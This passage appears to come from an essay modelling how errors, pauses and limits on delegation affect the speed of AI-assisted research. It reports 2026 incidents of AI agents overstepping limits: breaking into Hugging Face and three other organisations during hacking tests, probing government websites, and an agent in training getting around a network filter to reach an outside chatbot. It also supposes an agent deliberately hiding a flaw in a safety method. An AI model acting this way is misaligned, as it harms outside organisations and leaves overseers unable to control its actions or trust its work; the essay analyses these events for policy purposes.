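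Competition could matter as much as the size of the delay. A developer that takes 44% longer would fall behind if its rivals don't slow down, but not if everyone accepts a similar limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown of frontier AI development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A voluntary agreement would be hardest to keep once agents had become very fast, because a developer would then gain the most by breaking it.

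### Errors and stoppages

So far B has been the pace of delegated research when everything goes to plan. Suppose a share d of the time goes to waste because people have to stop the agents or redo their work. The pace falls to B(1 − d), and delegation loses its whole advantage when:

d = 1 − A/B

This equals the share of speed lost to the limit. With the human shares of 30% and 10%, delegation breaks even when it wastes 15% of the year (about eight weeks) at g = 2 and 49% (about 25 weeks) at g = 10. Under Greenblatt's rule, the figures are just under five weeks and about 16 weeks.

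AI companies stopped work in 2026 after agents took unauthorised actions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

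In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

A second pause at OpenAI was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in training had got around a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

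Two weeks is 4% of a year, less than the lowest break-even figure, and the August pause stopped only part of OpenAI's work. One such pause a year is therefore a minor loss. Three a year, if they stopped all research, would cancel the advantage of delegation at g = 2 under Greenblatt's rule, but would remove only about a third of it at g = 10. As agents get faster, developers can lose more weeks and still gain from delegation, so the time lost to stoppages becomes a weaker argument for human control unless incidents also become more frequent or more serious.

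Limits on research assistants also might not have prevented these pauses. The agents were being tested or trained, not doing research that someone had delegated to them. A company that let its researchers use AI only to answer questions could still have run the same hacking test and had the same incident. To avoid it, the company would also have needed tighter control over testing and training.

If agents misbehave and a company pauses all tool use by its best models, a researcher who reviews her agent's finished work loses the agent, just as a colleague who never checks the work does. Someone who only asks the AI questions can carry on. Such pauses therefore slow work under most forms of human control too, and they narrow the speed gap with unsupervised agents mainly for people who only ask the AI questions.

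Errors could waste much more time than pauses, depending on how long they go unnoticed. Suppose agents make a mistake in the third month of a year-long project and build on it until people discover it at the end. Redoing nine months of work extends the project to 21 months, so d is 9/21, or 0.43. At g = 10, the same project would take about 23 months with the limit, so delegation keeps only a small advantage. Under Greenblatt's rule, the limited project would take about 17 months, and delegation would be slower. A monthly review would have caught the mistake within weeks, assuming that the reviewer recognised it and that someone would eventually have found it either way. If an agent deliberately hides a flaw in a safety method, people may discover it only after they have relied on the method, when redoing the work can't undo the harm.
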